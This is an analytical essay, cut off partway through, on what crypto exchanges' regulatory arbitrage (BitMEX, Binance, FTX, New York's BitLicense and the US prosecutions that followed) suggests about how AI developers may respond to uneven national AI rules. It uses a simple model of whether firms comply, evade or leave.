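# Lessons from crypto regulatory arbitrage for governing open and distributed AI development

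## Uneven rules and a firm's choice to comply, leave or evade

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging a business so that it falls under a weaker rule while its economic activity stays much the same. Crypto firms, which issue, trade and store digital tokens, have done this for more than a decade by choosing where to incorporate, whom to serve and which rules to ignore. Governments responded with licences, fines, bans and prosecutions. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face safety rules that differ between countries, and much of what they make crosses borders as easily as a token does. The crypto record offers some evidence about what AI firms will do and which kinds of enforcement will change their behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on whether firms in the two industries face the same choice with similar consequences.

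The term "regulatory arbitrage" developed in offshore finance. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces it to the era of financial deregulation and finds little agreement today on what it covers. Some writers apply it to every kind of legal avoidance, which Murray thinks encourages the belief that all regulation is futile.

The narrower definitions share a core idea, which is the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, locates regulatory arbitrage in this gap, and Victor Fleischer's abstract, which TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010) reprints, describes parties who restructure a deal to exploit it. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, retells Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save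 tax. The business stays the same but its tax bill is smaller, and the move is rational as long as the saving exceeds the extra cost of the arrangement.

The gap in rules can lie between two countries or between two legal categories within one jurisdiction. Before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes seed producers who met EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals. The resulting crops had qualities similar to those of genetically modified crops but were not legally classed as such.

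### Who the actors are

Crypto runs on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. An exchange is a company where customers swap ordinary money for tokens, or one token for another. It usually holds the tokens for them, and most regulated exchanges must establish who a customer is before serving them (KYC, "know your customer"). A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and its issuer can usually freeze it. A smart-contract developer writes programs that sit on a blockchain and run automatically when someone calls them. Once a program is published, there may be no one who can change it, including the developer. Miners earn coins for the computing work that adds entries to the ledgers of Bitcoin and some other tokens. They need chips, electricity and a building, but not customers.

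On the AI side, a developer trains models and usually sells access to them. A compute provider rents out the chips that developers use to train and run them. An open-weight publisher, often itself a developer, releases a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A decentralised training project trains one model on computers contributed by many independent parties, with no single party in full control. In distributed training, by contrast, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites and can still be held responsible for the whole run.

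Some actors in crypto roughly correspond to actors in AI. Smart-contract developers and open-weight publishers both release something they may be unable to take back, and miners and compute providers both run warehouses full of chips. But even the better comparisons are only partial, since compute providers depend on customers for revenue and miners have no customers.

### Avoiding a rule, changing it and breaking it

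In *When Code Isn't Law*, Wu (2003) sought to explain why millions of music listeners were ignoring copyright law by using file-sharing programs, while most other laws remained effective. Wu treats a law as a burden. People who dislike the burden can try to change the law, mainly by lobbying or litigation, or they can avoid it, which leaves its text unchanged but lowers their chance of punishment.

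Organised industries tend to lobby against a rule, while scattered individuals tend to evade it. Suppose that driving at 80 miles per hour is worth $50 to a driver and carries a 20 per cent chance of a $500 ticket. The expected fine is $100, so the driver keeps to the limit. If a $40 radar detector removes all risk of a ticket, the driver buys it, speeds, and ends up $10 ahead. A campaign to repeal the speed limit would cost $100,000, or only $1 each if 100,000 drivers shared the bill, but it probably never starts because repeal would also benefit drivers who didn't contribute.

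If the same logic applies to AI, a few large developers would spend mostly on changing the rules, while loosely organized volunteers would get around them. This is at most a tendency, since a rich company can pay to do both.

Wu distinguishes two forms of avoidance, evasion and what the legal philosopher Leo Katz calls "avoision". Evasion lowers the odds of being punished for breaking a law, for example by wearing a mask to rob a bank, paying a bribe or using a radar detector. Avoision exploits the gap between a law's purpose and its stated limits, as when a pornographer who fears decency laws publishes the photographs in the same volume as earnest essays on marriage. Regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense is avoision, whereas a firm that serves customers without a licence the law plainly requires, and hopes nobody notices, is breaking the law.

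The line is less clear than these terms suggest, because a firm with a new product often cannot know which side it is on until a court rules. In the *Georgetown Law Journal*'s summary of his article (*Volume 107*), Partnoy argues that scholars should stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and should ask, among other things, whether the people doing it reasonably believed they deserved the lighter treatment.

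Firms also combine avoiding the law with trying to change it. Pollman and Barry coined the term *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* for companies such as Uber and Airbnb that made changing the law part of their business plan. Some of these companies entered a market fast, tried to grow too big to ban, and called on their users for political support when regulators came. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply Wu's scheme to AI. They classify federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place, as a possible way to avoid data-protection law, and open-source releases as a possible way to steer future law toward exemptions. They add that such techniques may still provide the promised protection. A regulator can therefore infer little about a firm's motive from the technique alone.

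Wu returned to the subject in *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (2017), arguing that early internet firms avoided the law through concealment or geography, while later ones instead made regulated conduct look like unregulated conduct. Crypto complicates that history because its firms used geography again. An exchange such as Binance could change its registered seat and keep its customers.

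### Rules that follow the firm and rules that follow the customer

How a government words a rule determines whether a firm can escape it by moving. A location rule applies to firms that are established or operate in a country, so a firm can escape it by leaving. A market-access rule applies to any firm that serves customers in the country, wherever the firm is based, so a firm that moves must still comply, give up those customers or serve them unlawfully.

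Crypto regulation has both location and market-access rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, makes the location rule the minimum, so countries should license or register the crypto service providers created there. The market-access rule is optional. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) reproduces the standard's wording that countries "may also require" a licence from providers that serve customers on their territory. In a 2025 survey, 80 of the 96 jurisdictions with a licensing regime applied at least the location rule. FATF puts the share that also license by activity, regardless of where the provider is established, at 46 per cent. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026) summarises a later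 count, in which more than a third of jurisdictions with such regimes require a licence from certain offshore providers. The two figures are somewhat hard to reconcile. By either figure, a provider can serve customers in many countries from abroad without a local licence, and FATF concedes that the flexibility in its standard can allow regulatory arbitrage.

A market-access rule can also be hard to enforce. Many of the countries that have adopted one told FATF that they struggle to detect offshore providers and to get timely help from foreign authorities.

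The EU's AI Act has tied its rules to market access from the start. Yew and colleagues explain that it covers systems that a provider places on the EU market and systems whose outputs people use in the EU, and that a provider established elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU.

### A game in three steps

Governments rarely begin with the wider rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe a sequence in which they arrive at it.

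In step one, a government regulates conduct in its own territory, where it has police, agencies and information and can find violations more easily. Enforcing rules abroad is expensive. In step two, the firm adapts its product to the rule, withdraws from the market, or evades. Lancieri and colleagues define evasion as moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. This definition is broader than Wu's because it includes lawful relocation as well as hidden law-breaking. The broader definition is more useful for comparing industries because a firm that relocates seldom knows for certain which of the two it is doing.

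How hard it is to evade a rule depends heavily on what the firm sells. Customs officers can seize cars at a port, but small, valuable goods such as drugs get through more often. Digital services don't pass through a port at all, and gambling sites have long served countries that prohibit them. Google had books for Google Books scanned in the United States, where it could plead fair use. Because copyright law is territorial, it escaped liability in the EU even though European readers used the result.

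In step three, the government acts again, either tolerating the evasion or extending its reach. Competition authorities in the US and the EU have extended theirs and now pursue cartels that raise domestic prices, wherever the members made their agreement. After a court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored.

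Lancieri and colleagues find four places where the game can come to rest:

1. The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or because policing evasion would cost more than it gains.
2. Firms comply, because evasion costs too much or because they expect the government to close the gap.
3. Some firms comply and others evade, and the government lives with it.
4. Firms withdraw.

They also say that evasion is fairly rare, even among firms that deliver digital goods, partly because firms anticipate step three. They give no count to support this. If they are right, a credible threat to extend a rule deters some evasion before anyone enforces the rule. In a plainer summary of the same research, Lancieri and colleagues attribute the mixed outcome to governments lacking the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, especially where enforcement needs help from abroad.

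A country with light regulation can gain jobs and exports when firms evade stricter rules elsewhere, as Ireland did with technology companies, and so has a reason to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible international outcomes: separate local regimes that tolerate some arbitrage, harmonisation by agreement, one large market's rule spreading worldwide because firms prefer a single product (the "Brussels effect"), or fragmentation. They expect AI rules to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments treat AI as a matter of national security.

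Extending a rule does not always close the gap. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but whether that law covers training done outside the EU is an open question. A market-access rule can therefore depend on a location rule, and a developer may still gain by training abroad.

### When evasion pays

A little arithmetic shows what moves a firm from one response to another. Let a firm earn R in a strict market. Complying with the rule costs C. Moving the business to a laxer country while continuing to serve the strict market costs M, and brings a penalty F with probability p. The firm then chooses among three payoffs:

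- comply: R − C
- evade: R − M − pF
- leave: 0

Take R = 100, C = 20 and M = 5. Complying yields 80. Evading yields 95 less the expected penalty.

| Probability of penalty (p) | Comply | Evade, F = 60 | Evade, F = 300 | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 92 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 89 | 65 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 65 | −55 | 0 |

With a penalty of 60, evasion beats compliance when p is below 0.25, but with a penalty of 300, p must be below 0.05. In general, the firm evades when p is less than (C − M)/F, provided complying is profitable.

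The top row shows a rule that depends only on where the firm is located. A firm that has really moved breaks no rule, so p is zero and evasion pays whenever moving costs less than complying. A market-access rule, which applies based on where the customer is, makes a penalty possible but not necessarily likely. If the government never detects violations, the firm has the same incentives as in the top row.

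R has dropped out of the formula, so the size of the market determines whether a firm would rather leave but doesn't affect its choice between complying and evading, unless the penalty grows with the market. A government can make the penalty grow this way by excluding firms it catches evading. If it can fine a firm 60 and also shut it out for three further years, each worth 80 to a compliant firm, the penalty is 300 (ignoring any discount for later years). The threat then deters evasion at a much lower rate of detection than the fine alone would require.

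If very heavy rules raise C to 120, compliance loses money. With F = 60, the firm evades even if punishment is certain, because it still makes 95 − 60 = 35. With F = 300, it leaves once p passes about 0.32. Firms respond to a burdensome rule by evading if enforcement is weak and leaving if it is strong, so the government doesn't get the compliant firms it presumably wanted in either case.

The firm can also spend money to lower p, as Wu's driver did. Suppose F is 300 and p is 0.2, so evading yields only 35. If the firm spends 8 on false paperwork and a chain of shell companies, and this lowers p to 0.02, evading yields 81, which is 1 more than the firm would get by being honest.

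Real figures for AI are scarce. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, against a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. If moving were free and the fine were €35 million, evasion would pay only if the chance of punishment were below about 1.1 per cent. But this calculation compares a high cost estimate for one system with the maximum fine. A typical fine might be far lower, which would make evasion worthwhile at a higher chance of punishment. The same researchers found little documented avoision under the Act so far, since firms were still working out how to respond, and drew many of their examples from other fields.

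### What the arithmetic omits

The model leaves out reputation. Pollman argues that aggressive arbitrage can erode a company's "social license", meaning the approval of the people its business affects, which makes everything else it does more expensive. Pollman also points out that laws come in bundles, so a founder who dislikes one rule in California cannot leave it behind and keep the engineers, the investors and the rest of the legal system. This bundling makes M much larger than the legal fees for a new registration, and it may be the best explanation of why there is less arbitrage than the differences between countries would permit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists other constraints that Fleischer identified, including professional and ethical ones.

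The model also omits personal liability. The company pays the fine, F, and can treat it as a business expense, but an executive who is sent to prison cannot pass the sentence on to shareholders. Executives may therefore refuse a gamble that is expected to profit the company. They may also accept one that is expected to lose the company money, if they keep the profit and the company pays the fine.

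A firm can partly influence C and p through politics, because threatening to leave is also a way to lobby. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to laxer countries. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists such "regulatory flight" among the reasons organisations do not develop AI systems in certain regions. Marwala argues from incentives and names no developer that moved. Abiri (2025) disputes the premise in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that investment flows toward regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that companies and politicians use talk of an international race to justify dropping oversight. If Abiri is right, a good rule can raise R, which the model holds fixed. Both could be right, since a firm might dislike the cost of a rule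 and still value the market that the rule makes trustworthy. A public threat to leave is poor evidence for either position, because a firm that wants a softer law will make one whether or not it intends to go.

The largest omission is harm to others. The firm that gains one point by hiding behind shell companies ignores what its customers or strangers lose. A government could try to set the expected penalty equal to the expected harm, but no firm can pay more than it owns. If the possible harm exceeds that amount, raising the fine above it adds no deterrence.

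### Five features that decide the comparison

How far crypto's history carries over to AI depends on where each activity stands on five points.

The first is how easily the activity moves (M). A firm can move its registered office or a software file to another country in an afternoon, but it can't move a data centre or a crypto mine that quickly, although a mine's owner can ship the machines. M differs from actor to actor, so comparing "crypto" with "AI" as a whole is too coarse.

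How much a firm needs rich markets also affects its choice. An exchange that relies on American and European customers would lose a great deal if it were shut out of those markets. A crypto miner sells into a world market and can be shut out of very little of it. A publisher that gives an AI model away may have no revenue to cut off.

A firm's chance of being penalised depends on how visible its activity is to regulators. Many blockchains are public ledgers that show transactions but not who made them. Regulation Tomorrow reports that authorities still have trouble identifying who controls or sufficiently influences decentralised finance, the financial services that run on smart contracts. Large AI training runs need a lot of chips and electricity in one place, so somebody usually notices them. That may not hold when many parties each contribute a small amount of computing.

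A control point is a person, firm or machine that an activity needs and that a government can reach. In Wu's account, copyright enforcement had relied on the few companies able to distribute works on a mass scale. File-sharing programs made those companies unnecessary, so enforcers had to pursue millions of individual users instead. Wu thought few other areas of law were so exposed. AI has at least one control point in chip production. Lancieri and colleagues note that a single foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the chips that train large models, and that Nvidia leads in designing them. A control point that far up the supply chain may still be of little use against someone who already has the chips, or who only wants to run a finished model.

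Finally, some of the harm in crypto can be reversed. A stablecoin issuer can freeze stolen tokens and an exchange can repay its customers, sometimes years later, so a penalty after the event can still do some good. If an open-weight model enables serious harm, enforcement after its release can punish the publisher and deter others, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

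## How crypto exchanges used the gaps between countries

A crypto exchange consists mostly of a website, a record of customers' balances and a stock of tokens, none of which ties it to a particular country. *Global Trends in Cryptocurrency Regulation* (Xiong and Luo, 2024) examined laws around the world and found at least 71 countries that did not regulate cryptocurrencies, which gave exchange owners many places to go. It also cites earlier research suggesting that moving between exchanges and legal territories costs relatively little, which means M is small in the comply-leave-evade model.

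The best evidence of how exchanges used this freedom comes from American cases against BitMEX and Binance, because investigators obtained the firms' internal messages. But the sample is skewed, since the agencies that caught both firms also wrote the accounts, and exchanges that moved abroad lawfully left no comparable record.

### A company in the Seychelles

BitMEX opened for trading in November 2014. It took deposits only in bitcoin and let customers use borrowed money to bet on bitcoin's price, with bets eventually reaching up to 100 times their own stake. Its founders, Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed, incorporated the company that ran it in the Seychelles. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, later sued. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020),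 the company never had operations or employees in the Seychelles.

Hayes explained the choice to investors in March 2015. He wrote that currency exchanges there needed no financial licence if they did all their business offshore, and that bitcoin derivatives were unregulated everywhere. He also relied on a gap between legal categories. Because BitMEX handled only bitcoin and never exchanged it for ordinary money, he thought it had no duty to identify its customers, so they could sign up with just an email address. If both arguments held, C would be close to zero and BitMEX would break no law.

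Hayes doesn't seem to have expected this to last. Shortly before the launch, he wrote to Delo that an email address would be enough "until we feel significant pressure to do otherwise". He also told the investors that BitMEX would need a licence from a respected jurisdiction to attract the largest traders, and that he was looking at New Zealand, the Isle of Man, Jersey and Gibraltar.

The weak point was the condition that all business be done offshore. Under American law, a firm that took futures orders from Americans and held their deposits had to register with the CFTC and identify its customers, wherever it was incorporated. The CFTC alleged that BitMEX had accepted bitcoin worth more than $11 billion from at least 85,000 accounts with some American link. The Seychelles company didn't change BitMEX's duties toward those customers, but it gave the founders an answer when business partners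 asked about compliance. In 2016, for example, Hayes told an American exchange that Seychelles law didn't require BitMEX to do more checks. BitMEX announced that it would start identifying its customers only in August 2020, less than two months before the CFTC sued.

### No headquarters

Binance opened in July 2017, quickly became the world's largest exchange, and said for years that it had no headquarters. When a firm claims not to be based in any country, each regulator whose rules depend on where a firm is based can assume that another regulator is responsible, and one that wants help from a foreign authority must first work out which authority to ask. In the model, the claim lowers p.

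Splitting an exchange into many companies gave less protection against a market-access rule. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the main anti-money-laundering law, applies that law to any foreign money transmitter that does a substantial part of its business in the United States. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) covers three Binance companies and mentions others that helped run the exchange. FinCEN treated the three as one business because the chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, owned and controlled them all. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) did the same with BitMEX's five companies, which shared offices, staff, directors and a website. The corporate structure seems to have protected the owners only until regulators looked at the companies together.

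### Binance.US and the customers who stayed

In June 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers from its main platform, Binance.com. That September it opened a separate exchange for them, Binance.US, which offered fewer products and whose operator registered with FinCEN. A firm could do this honestly, and somebody at Binance wanted to. The chief compliance officer pressed for what he called a "clean block" of Americans on the main platform, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the company. (OFAC, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, enforces American economic sanctions.)

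Binance treated Americans differently depending on how much they traded. According to the Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the company admitted that it announced a block on American customers while working to keep the most valuable ones, the "VIPs". Executives including Zhao planned to help them register new accounts in the names of offshore companies. In July 2020, a colleague asked the compliance officer how to take on a new American customer. He replied that such customers should join Binance.US, but that if their volume was "really very big" his team would push the main platform to accept them as an exception.

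Binance sorted its users this way because of the revenue at stake. FinCEN found that VIPs from all countries brought in between two-thirds and three-quarters of Binance.com's trading revenue in 2019, and that American users at times accounted for roughly 15 to 20 per cent of its transaction fees. In October 2020, a single American VIP accounted for 12 per cent of all trading on the platform.

The block was weak for smaller customers too. For its first two years, Binance had no geographic controls. From the summer of 2019 it identified users who connected from the United States, but until January 2021 it let them carry on if they declared that they weren't American, even when it had information to the contrary. According to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, an internal report more than a year after the announcement still attributed 16 per cent of registered users to the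 United States, more than to any other country. In the next monthly report, Binance relabelled the Americans "UNKWN", for unknown. Binance neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond the facts in its guilty plea, but in that plea it admitted keeping Americans whom it had said it would block.

BitMEX had tried a simpler version without a licensed affiliate. In September 2015 the CFTC published orders stating that it regarded bitcoin as a commodity, which removed most of the doubt about whether American derivatives law applied. BitMEX then announced it was leaving the American market. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Information* (2024), a charging document, describes a location check that BitMEX ran only once for each customer and an internal rule against customers in restricted countries that exempted only American connections. The company pleaded guilty to the charge in 2024.

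A licensed affiliate can make evasion more profitable than compliance when it otherwise would not be. For the earlier firm, with R = 100, M = 5 and F = 300, evading yielded 35 at p = 0.2, while complying yielded 80. Suppose the firm now moves customers who bring in 30 to an affiliate that costs 5 to run lawfully, and keeps a few large traders who bring in 70 on the unlicensed platform. If the affiliate convinces regulators that the firm has complied, so that p falls to 0.02, the firm keeps 100 − 5 − 5 − (0.02 × 300) = 84.

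The arrangement beats honest compliance only while p stays below about 0.033, so it depends on regulators believing the affiliate is what it claims to be. FinCEN concluded that Binance set up Binance.US as part of a scheme to keep lucrative American users while redirecting regulators' attention.

The cost of complying, C, includes lost customers as well as lawyers and software. Zhao admitted knowing that identity checks would send some customers elsewhere. For an exchange that competes on quick, anonymous sign-up, losing those customers may well cost more than the lawyers and software.

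### A new law in the Bahamas

In 2021, FTX, another large exchange, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, which had passed a law on digital-asset exchanges in 2020. Like Binance, it ran a separate exchange for Americans. The law's influence on the move is hard to judge, because Hong Kong's strict pandemic quarantine gave FTX's managers, who travelled often, another good reason to leave.

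A licence from a friendly regulator shows customers and business partners that the firm has been approved, which a shell company in the Seychelles can't do, so R may rise while C stays fairly low. Token issuers seem to have valued this approval too. Xiong and Luo report that many projects planning to sell new tokens to the public avoided strict countries and went to Switzerland and Singapore, which had accommodating legal frameworks. Both already had well-established financial regulators, and the projects could have gone to dozens of countries with no crypto rules instead.

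The licence did not make FTX safe for its customers. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after news reports that a closely tied trading firm, Alameda Research, held much of its wealth in FTX's own token. Xiong and Luo list as one cause the lack of a clear separation between the exchange and its trading activities. Customers who took the Bahamian licence as a sign of safety could not easily have seen this problem from outside.

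### What the exchanges could not leave behind

All these arrangements separated the company's legal address from much of what it needed to make money, above all customers in rich countries. Zhao told senior managers that the United States represented 20 to 30 per cent of Binance's potential revenue, and American users generated more than $1.6 billion in profit for Binance between August 2017 and October 2022.

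Leaving the American market would have cost exchanges more than those figures show. An exchange is useful only if somebody is ready to take the other side of a trade at any moment, and large American trading firms often filled that role. In 2014, when BitMEX had little business, it courted a Chicago firm to be its first lead market maker. Zhao wrote in 2019 that Binance would not have grown so big if it had blocked Americans from the first day. An exchange that gives up its American traders also becomes less attractive to everyone else, an effect the simple model leaves out because it treats revenue in each market as separate.

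Exchanges also needed dollars. BitMEX's refusal to handle ordinary money was part of its legal argument, yet it had to pay its staff and owners. According to the Department of Justice, it had no corporate bank account in its own name and used the account of a Hong Kong company that Delo owned on paper. Executives told the bank that this company was in information technology. Between 2015 and 2019, more than $100 million in dollar transfers went through the account, using another bank that processed dollar payments for the Hong Kong bank. Binance worked with an American financial institution to offer a dollar stablecoin, which had more than $23 billion in circulation by November 2022.

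The CFTC alleged that about half of BitMEX's workforce was in the United States, including at least 56 people in San Francisco. The company stored data with Amazon, ran its email on Google and applied for American trademarks. FinCEN counted more than 100 people working for Binance in the United States, including its chief technology officer. This fits Pollman's point that laws come in bundles. The founders wanted American engineers, suppliers and trademark law without American financial regulation, but using any of the three brought them within reach of an American court.

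Founders are harder to relocate than companies. Hayes was an American citizen with property in the United States, and Reed did most of his work there. Zhao was a Canadian who lived outside the United States, but he understood the risk of arrest. In June 2019 he summed up the American position for a senior employee: "if our citizens use your services we can arrest/catch you". In November 2023 he pleaded guilty in person at a federal court in Washington state.

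### New York's BitLicense

The opposite worry about strict rules is that they drive honest businesses away, and the usual example in crypto is New York. In June 2015 the state's Department of Financial Services finalised the BitLicense, a licence required for companies offering virtual-currency services to New Yorkers. The application fee was $5,000, as CFO reported, but Jesse Powell, chief executive of the exchange Kraken, put his company's legal costs for an application at about $100,000 in Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Execs Snub New York Despite Blockchain Push*.

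By mid-August, Fortune (2015) had listed ten companies that had left New York, including Kraken, Bitfinex, Poloniex, LocalBitcoins and Paxful. It called the list incomplete. WAMC, a public radio network in Albany, added ShapeShift and named Coinbase, itBit, Coinsetter and Bitreserve among the companies that stayed.

Reporters called this an exodus, though some of the companies, such as Kraken in San Francisco and Bitfinex in Hong Kong, had never been based in New York. They stopped serving New Yorkers and carried on everywhere else, which counts as leaving in the model even though they didn't relocate. Kraken said that the protection of New York law enforcement came at "a price that exceeds the market opportunity", which also fits the model. A fixed cost of $100,000 is trivial for a firm with a million customers in the state but ruinous for one with a thousand, so a rule like this tends to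 remove small firms first.

Coinsetter seriously considered not applying for a licence, but its founder, Jaron Lukasiewicz, told Fortune that having one might help people feel safer using the company. This is a small, early example of the effect Abiri describes, in which regulation raises R.

Almost three years later, ShapeShift's chief executive, Erik Voorhees, called the BitLicense "an absolute failure" at a crypto conference in Manhattan (Wieczner, 2018). Voorhees and Powell, who shared the stage, had both withdrawn from the state, so they had a motive to criticise the licence. But a state spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that New York had approved six companies, a low number for a financial centre. That number doesn't measure how many New Yorkers lost access to a service they wanted, since one large licensed exchange can replace several small ones.

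The rule also had some effect on BitMEX, which ignored most others. In 2015 a potential partner asked Hayes where the exchange did business, and he replied that it accepted customers globally "except for NY State". At the time, BitMEX still took customers from the rest of the United States. New York's specific rule apparently led BitMEX to officially exclude customers in that state before general federal laws led it to exclude those in the rest of the country. BitMEX later ran an office in Manhattan anyway.

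### Does trading move?

A list of departing firms doesn't show whether trading left with them. *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2020) tests two opposing predictions. Some scholars and policymakers expect regulation to push trading into laxer countries, while others expect it to attract traders by making the law clearer. The paper examines trading volumes after regulatory events, both in the jurisdiction that acted and worldwide. If the first group is right, volume should fall in a country that tightens its rules, and some of it should reappear abroad.

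*Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020) found that regulation had no effect on trading volume for Bitcoin and Ethereum, which dominate the market. *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (2020) concluded that capital flight should not be a first-order concern for policymakers, and extended the argument to other kinds of business, which should be less likely to relocate than crypto trading. This research also noted that exchanges based in the United States, or serving customers there, sometimes avoid listing tokens. Regulation may therefore have changed which smaller tokens Americans could buy, even though it did not move most trading elsewhere.

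Two years earlier, Raphael Auer and Stijn Claessens, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had reached a result that seemed different. Their summary of the work describes an event study of 151 regulatory events from January 2015 to mid-2018. An event study compares a price just after an announcement with what it would probably have been without the announcement, and averages over many announcements so that unrelated news tends to cancel out.

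Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency market reactions to regulatory news*, found that prices fell most on news of general bans or of decisions to treat tokens as securities, and less on news about money-laundering controls. Prices rose strongly when governments moved toward legal frameworks designed for crypto. Auer and Claessens infer that crypto markets rely on regulated financial institutions and that national markets are partly separate, so customers cannot simply take their business to another country. BitMEX's trouble with its bank account illustrates the reliance on regulated institutions.

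Both findings can be true because the price of bitcoin can change without a change in where people trade it. Suppose traders learn that a country with a tenth of the world's demand for bitcoin may ban it. They expect fewer buyers, so the price drops at once on every exchange, in both strict and lax countries. Each exchange can still keep the same share of trading.

The studies still disagree about trading volume. BIS's *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018) reports that transaction volumes and numbers of users also react substantially to regulatory news, whereas Feinstein and Werbach found no effect on trading volume, even worldwide. Both could be right if announcements cause a brief burst of activity but no lasting change. The two teams may also have counted different kinds of transaction. The finding on prices seems firmer, since a price is easier to observe than where a trade happens.

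The Binance case suggests another reason for caution when a study of trading volumes finds no flight after a rule takes effect. An American who used Binance.com before the rule and kept using it afterwards did not move, and by late 2020 Binance no longer labelled that customer as American in its own reports. A finding of no flight can therefore mean either that traders accept regulation or that they could evade it so easily that they had no need to leave. In the first case a government can tighten its rules without much fear of losing the market, but in the second the rules had not yet been enforced well enough to show whether the market would leave.

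Later writing on arbitrage is more pessimistic than Feinstein and Werbach, but it concerns firms more than trading. Draganidis (2022), in *Jurisdictional arbitrage*, uses the BitLicense and two sets of EU rules to argue that governments acting alone have already failed to make their frameworks arbitrage-proof. The analysis is theoretical and uses no trading data. Xiong and Luo's examples of token issuers in Switzerland and Singapore also show only where projects set up. Neither work contradicts Feinstein and Werbach's null result on trading, because an exchange can register in a new country and keep its customers without any of them noticing.

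## What prosecutions, fines and bans did to exchanges

Between 2020 and 2025 the United States brought criminal cases against four large offshore exchanges: BitMEX, Binance, KuCoin and OKX. All four companies pleaded guilty and stayed in business, so we can examine what each did differently afterwards.

The legal basis was much the same each time, a market-access rule that requires any exchange serving Americans to register and guard against money laundering. When Binance pleaded guilty, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said, in remarks published by the Department of Justice, "if you serve U.S. customers, you must obey U.S. law."

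### BitMEX

In October 2020, Manhattan prosecutors charged BitMEX's three founders and an early employee, Gregory Dwyer, on the same day the CFTC sued. The founders gave up their executive posts within days. In August, the company had announced that customers would have to verify their identities by February 2021. After the charges, it moved that deadline up to early November 2020.

In August 2021 BitMEX agreed to pay $100 million to settle with the CFTC and FinCEN. Its founders, Hayes, Delo and Reed, pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to set up an anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay $10 million each. Hayes received two years' probation, including six months of home detention, and the other two received probation alone. BitMEX itself pleaded guilty in 2024, and in January 2025 a judge fined it a further $100 million.

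BitMEX began to identify its customers and replaced its management, but the effect on the market is less clear. Binance let people trade with only an email address until August 2021, so traders who disliked BitMEX's new checks had about nine months to use a larger rival that had none. BitMEX had been the leading market for bitcoin derivatives in 2019 and never regained that position. However, it was already losing market share before the charges, so the prosecution can't be the only cause of its decline.

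### Binance's guilty plea

Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to running an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, failing to register and breaking sanctions law. It broke sanctions law because its software, which pairs buyers with sellers, matched customers in the United States with customers in Iran. American law forbids the two groups to trade with each other. Binance knew it had many customers in both countries but did nothing to stop the software from pairing them. American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* reports that these trades totalled more than $898 million, over at least 1.1 million transactions, between January 2018 and May 2022.

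The company agreed to forfeit about $2.51 billion and pay a fine of about $1.81 billion, or $4.32 billion in all. FinCEN announced a penalty of $3.4 billion, and OFAC announced one of $968 million. These figures overlap, because the Department of Justice credited about $1.8 billion of the $4.32 billion toward the other agencies' settlements.

Zhao resigned as part of the deal, paid $50 million and later served four months in prison. Blockworks' *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao's plea deal* reported that he also accepted a three-year ban on running the company. Binance took on two outside monitors, one reporting to the Department of Justice and one to FinCEN, and promised FinCEN that it would leave the United States completely. Prosecutors did not try to close the exchange, and the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023) describes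 the deal as designed to keep the company operating.

### KuCoin and OKX

The operator of KuCoin pleaded guilty in January 2025 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It agreed to pay about $297 million and to stay out of the American market for at least two years. Its two founders, Chun Gan and Ke Tang, avoided trial through deferred-prosecution agreements, under which they each gave up about $2.7 million and left the company's management.

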